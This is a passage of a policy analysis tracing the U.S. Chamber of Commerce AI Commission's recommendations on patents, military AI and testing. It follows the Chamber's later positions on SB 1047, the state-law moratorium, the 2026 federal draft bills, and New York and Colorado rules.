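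The commissioners also discussed *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on two patent applications, and a federal appeals court ruled that an inventor must be human. The commissioners called the assumption of human inventors a "major constraint to AI patent eligibility", but this confuses who can be an inventor, which the case decided, with whether AI software can be patented. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

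The commission's recommendations on intellectual property were modest. It asked policymakers to clarify patent eligibility, while recognizing that much AI development is open-source, and to consult widely before changing the rules on inventorship. It also called for more action against industrial espionage and more expert staff for the Patent and Trademark Office, and suggested that the office explore "provisional approvals" for applications under review. The commission did not say whether the holder of such an approval could sue a competitor, or what would happen if the office later rejected the application.

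Since then, courts and officials have provided the clarification, and Congress had still not amended Section 101 by the end of 2025. In April 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that simply applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. That September, a patent office panel upheld the eligibility of a new method for training AI models and warned examiners against rejecting AI inventions too broadly. The office's 2024 guidance on inventorship required a significant human contribution. Under the November 2025 guidance that replaced it, AI is a tool, and inventorship depends on whether a person conceived the invention.

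### Military AI

The commissioners made seven recommendations on national security, two more than appear in the report's summary. They wanted the United States to lead its allies in writing an international code of conduct for AI. The State Department had launched a declaration on military AI three weeks before the report came out. The commissioners doubted that global governance was possible, since adversaries might ignore rules that allies obeyed, so they also recommended that countries require AI-enabled weapons to comply with existing treaties and norms. In support, they cited an article by a retired American general and a former Chinese diplomat on how their two countries could reduce the risks together. They called for "constant dialogue" but did not say whether it should include China.

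The two recommendations missing from the summary are about the Pentagon's practices. In 2020, the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, including a requirement that people be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The commissioners found the later guidance too abstract and wanted the Pentagon to adopt NIST's risk framework, especially for its most common and riskiest systems. They also wanted it to stop collecting data separately for each weapons system, because this forces each new project to start from scratch.

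The commission made two more proposals that would directly help businesses. It said the Pentagon should simplify its purchasing and draw more on industry's expertise, and the United States and its NATO allies should open their defense investment funds to one another's companies. The commissioners called it "misplaced" to fear that China's fusion of civilian and military industry would decisively overtake American private enterprise. They were much calmer here than a witness they quoted earlier in the chapter, who described AI as a "full-spectrum attack" on the United States.

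The remaining recommendation is about safety. The commissioners warned that machine-learning systems "often fail in unpredictable and unknowable ways", with "potentially catastrophic consequences" in military use. These systems learn their behavior from examples rather than following rules written by engineers, and nobody can list every situation in which they will go wrong. For example, a system trained to recognize enemy vehicles in aerial photographs taken in summer might do well on more summer photographs, then mistake a snow-covered bus for a missile launcher.

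The commissioners wanted heavy investment in new methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing means running a system on chosen cases, and evaluation means judging the results. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does what its users need in the conditions they will face. A vehicle recognizer whose specification mentioned only summer photographs could pass verification but fail validation if its users also needed it to work in winter.

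The commission also wanted global norms of openness about how militaries test AI, so that an accident would be less likely to start a war. If a drone fires on the wrong target, the other side may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. It might be more willing to believe the drone malfunctioned if it knows how the drone's owner tests its weapons. Governments could describe their testing procedures without revealing the systems themselves. But a rival could not easily check the description, and a government could call a deliberate strike an accident.

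The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, already required realistic testing. The commissioners asked for money and better methods but set no standard that a system would have to meet before use.

The unpredictability that the commissioners described in military AI comes from machine learning, so it also affects civilian systems such as the Cleveland Clinic's stroke software. The commissioners asked for heavy spending on new tests for military AI because good ones were lacking, but they treated the lack of agreed standards for civilian AI as a reason not to require outside audits yet.

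## How the report was received and what the Chamber did with it

Several of the first news stories treated the report as a surprise. On the day it came out, Reuters (2023) called it "a departure from the business lobbying group's typical anti-regulatory stance", and Silicon UK's *US Chamber Of Commerce Seeks AI Regulation* called it a "surprising move". PYMNTS's *Chamber of Commerce Predicts ‘Virtually Every’ Business Will Use AI* reported that over the previous year or so, the Chamber had joined large technology companies in fighting antitrust measures and had sued the FTC for allegedly exceeding its powers.

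The best evidence for this reading is the report's call for legal safeguards on high-risk systems, required disclosure and a federal privacy law, all of which would have bound the Chamber's own members. But the Chamber had supported some AI rules since 2019, so the departure was smaller than the headlines suggested. Reuters cautioned that there might be "broad exceptions" to how the regulation would apply.

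Adam Thierer, the commissioner from the R Street Institute, presented the report he had helped write as a sound case for flexible regulation. In the R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*, he praised it as part of a "uniquely American approach to AI policy". He argued that detailed statutes soon fall behind because products that once took years or decades to change now take weeks or months. He preferred guidance that officials can revise like software, as NIST does with its numbered versions, backed by existing rules, the courts and "potentially some targeted new policies".

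His example was driverless cars, for which federal officials had issued several versions of voluntary guidance. But California also required companies to hold permits, so the voluntary guidance was not working alone. In October 2023, the state suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be ‘top priority’ for Congress* was less flattering. It described the report as "short on specifics" and as a sign that large companies "want to play a key role in crafting the rules". The first criticism is fair for the chapter on regulation, where the commissioners drafted no bill, but less fair for the chapters on jobs and defense. The second is consistent with the report's reliance on self-regulation.

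These readings overlap, since a business lobby can want real rules and also want to write them. They differ most in what they imply the Chamber would do next, especially whether it would support binding rules once somebody proposed them.

### The report in Washington

In May 2023, Quaadman submitted the report for the record of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". He hoped its findings would serve as "pillars" for future laws and regulations. Christina Montgomery, one of the commissioners, testified at the hearing, but on behalf of IBM. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and to require impact assessments for the riskier uses. Her proposals were close to the Commission's framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in his testimony and proposed a new agency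 to license the most powerful models.

The Chamber then used the report to support milder requests. In a June 2023 letter to Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) cited the report and argued for NIST's voluntary framework. On December 14, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) sent the report to the House Energy and Commerce Committee with nine recommendations of its own. These called for a new assistant secretary of commerce for emerging technology, money for research, a strategy for retraining workers and more resources for the patent office, among other things. They also called for an inventory of the laws that already apply to AI, a sensible first step under the Commission's principles. None of the nine would have placed a binding duty on companies that make or use AI.

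The December letter changed the central finding again, after the press release had already softened it. The letter warned that the government would fail "to take meaningful actions" to make the United States the global leader in AI. The Chamber kept the warnings about the economy and useful technology but dropped the one about individual rights.

All this is evidence that the Chamber used the report, but not that the report influenced anyone. The Chamber came closest to claiming influence after President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. In a statement reprinted in the Chamber of Commerce's *Regulating AI* (2023), the Chamber said it was "encouraging" that the order included several of the Commission's priorities. It praised the order's provisions on skilled workers, coordination within the government and faster work on standards, but warned the FTC and the Consumer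 Financial Protection Bureau not to treat the order as permission to "do as they please".

The order and the report overlapped on ideas that were common. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had urged the government to attract more foreign AI talent two years before the Chamber's commissioners did. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, which the commissioners had not proposed.

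The Chamber made a similar claim in December 2024, when a bipartisan House task force published its own report on AI. Jordan Crenshaw of C_TEC said in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings "closely align" with the Chamber's approach. This could be because the task force had learned from the Commission, or because both had heard from the same companies and agencies.

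### The pause and California's safety bill

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Richards (2023) responded for the Chamber on April 6, less than a month after the Commission's report. He wrote that policymakers must be "proactive" in building trust in AI, but that undemocratic countries would ignore a pause and use the time to gain an advantage. His examples of good governance were NIST's framework and a NATO review board, neither of which binds private companies.

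His position follows from the report, in which the commissioners opposed broad bans for the same reason. But it is weak evidence of whether the Chamber was sincere, because someone could reject a pause and still support strict rules.

Three commissioners, Brent Orrell, Chris Meserole and Thierer, made a similar case that week in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*. They pointed to treatments that a pause might delay, and argued that courts and regulators could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". This is looser than the framework they had just signed, which would require legal safeguards against anticipated problems before a high-risk system reached the public.

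California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was a harder test because it would have been binding. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which is separate from the U.S. Chamber, complained in a coalition letter of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability".

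On August 22, 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill "as drafted". It said there was "an important and appropriate role" for government regulation of AI, but that this bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts. It also worried about the bill's effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot easily control such a model after releasing it, so strict duties might discourage releases that small companies depend on.

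Newsom vetoed the bill in September. His main objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in a high-risk setting. The Commission's report supports the same objection, so the Chamber's opposition to the bill was consistent with the report.

The Chamber's point about duplication is weaker. Biden's order made the largest developers report their tests, but no federal law required them to have a safety plan or gave the government a comparable right to sue. The Chamber also named no amendment in the letter that would have won its support.

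### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws into a budget bill. On June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that they "strongly support" the moratorium. They pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in the states that year. They argued that even a state that passed no law would be affected, because companies would build one national product to satisfy the stricter states. They also said the moratorium would give Congress time to "consider and, as necessary, adopt tailored regulations".

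The Commission used the words "as necessary" but did not make this proposal. It had wanted Congress to fill gaps in the law and had not recommended preemption. Under the moratorium, state AI laws would have lost their force even if Congress never replaced them.

Richards (2025) had answered this objection three days earlier, writing that Americans would still be protected because the FTC could pursue unfair and deceptive practices and state attorneys general could enforce laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. His argument reasonably applies the Commission's first principle, which is to start with existing law.

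It leaves out the second principle. Discrimination law would still have applied to the retailer in the earlier example, but New York City could no longer have enforced its hiring law, which requires the kind of disclosure the commissioners had called for. This is the hardest of the Chamber's later positions to reconcile with the report.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. In December 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), Crenshaw commended him and said it was "essential" for Congress to set a federal framework. When the White House published an outline for a federal framework in March 2026, the Chamber's policy chief, Neil Bradley, welcomed it in the U.S. Chamber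 of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026). His short statement praised the prospect of a single set of rules but didn't discuss what the rules should require.

### The federal draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It came close to the trade the Chamber had described, in which federal rules would replace state ones. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In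 return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how the models are used.

According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft would also require these developers to undergo outside audits by federally licensed organizations and to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

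Other groups responded quickly to the draft. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology lobby, said that its "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said the draft should help advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the measure would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. The heads of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union rejected it as a "giveaway to the AI industry". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the audits but opposed preemption.

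The Chamber appears to have taken no public position on the draft. In his June 30 testimony to a House subcommittee on the Chamber's behalf (*Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, 2026), Durbin cited the Commission's report as a "policy roadmap" and asked Congress for a national, risk-based AI framework, but he did not mention the bipartisan framework that two House members had released that month.

The Chamber may have stayed silent because most businesses use AI but do not build frontier models, so the draft would have spared them few of the state rules they dislike. Another possible reason is that the commissioners had advised against mandatory audits until there were agreed standards, although the draft addressed their worry about lenient auditors by requiring auditors to be licensed. The silence does not mean the Chamber opposed the draft, but the draft was a federal bill with binding duties,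 and the Chamber did not say whether it met the Commission's principles.

Durbin did support other binding rules. He praised the Take It Down Act as a model for responding to new AI harms that existing law does not cover. He also urged Congress to pass the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that would limit how companies use data and let people opt out of certain decisions made with AI. The bill would partly deliver the federal privacy law the commissioners had wanted, and Durbin's support for it suggests that the Chamber does not oppose every new duty on business. It would also set a single national standard, which the Chamber considered its most important feature.

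On AI itself, Durbin was less definite than the commissioners, who had called for mandatory disclosure. He said targeted safeguards "may be appropriate" for high-impact uses, and that voluntary standards can often work better than "rigid mandates".

In July, Obernolte and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill drew on the June draft and kept the audits and transparency reports. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI, which would have to undergo the audits, supported them.

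### New York and Colorado

In October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, gave the Chamber's views on most of them:

| Bills | Subject | The Chamber's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Outside validation before a company may sell or use an AI system | Limit it to defined high-risk uses, and replace approval with risk assessment and documentation |
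| 2600, 2605 | Private lawsuits and rewards for whistleblowers | Opposed |
| 2599, 2603 | Chatbots and disclosure | Supports transparency, but the rules might cover ordinary software |
| 2601, 504 | Reports of AI incidents, and deepfakes | Supports the aims, but wants time to verify facts and narrower rules on deepfakes |

Tomkowitz also supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report dangers in good faith. He asked the council to settle its standards before enforcing them, and to consider whether it needed the bills now that New York State had passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models.

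This testimony follows the report more closely than the Chamber's other positions do. The commissioners had wanted stricter duties only for high-risk uses, companies to do their own impact assessments, and standards to come before audits. On bill 2602, the Chamber accepted that a city could impose duties on high-risk systems but opposed giving an outsider the power to keep a product off the market, which the commissioners had not proposed.

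Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act concerns how companies use AI to make decisions, which is where the commissioners thought the law should focus. The act had already passed, so the remaining argument was over the rules for carrying it out. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the state to wait at least a year after publishing its final rules, to allow a grace period, or to phase in the duties, starting with the most important, such as meaningful human review.

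Crenshaw's complaint about timing was fair, because the rules were due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind it later. But he also argued that several provisions went beyond the statute, and asked the state to narrow them. So even where a law regulated the use of AI, as the commissioners preferred, the Chamber tried to narrow and delay it, which is ordinary lobbying and compatible with accepting the law.

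### One federal framework

The Chamber answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that it opposes a patchwork of state laws rather than regulation itself. It took this position in November 2023, when it joined more than 60 state and local chambers in asking state leaders to leave comprehensive AI regulation to the federal government. The argument is strongest for small firms, because a company with ten employees may sell in a dozen states and cannot hire a lawyer for each. Durbin cited the Chamber's own survey, in which 65% of small businesses worried that fragmented rules would raise their legal and compliance costs.

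The answer is coherent, since someone can oppose fifty sets of rules and sincerely want one. It also explains the Chamber's support for a national privacy law. It fits less well with the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal ones. It also doesn't explain why the Chamber has been much more specific about preemption, endorsing a ten-year term, than about the duties a federal AI law should contain.

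Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposes preempting state AI laws even if the federal law imposes its own duties. He told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", and that states had protected people while Congress stalled. His argument depends partly on how long Congress takes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that trade groups were still arguing for a single national law in late November, after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut.
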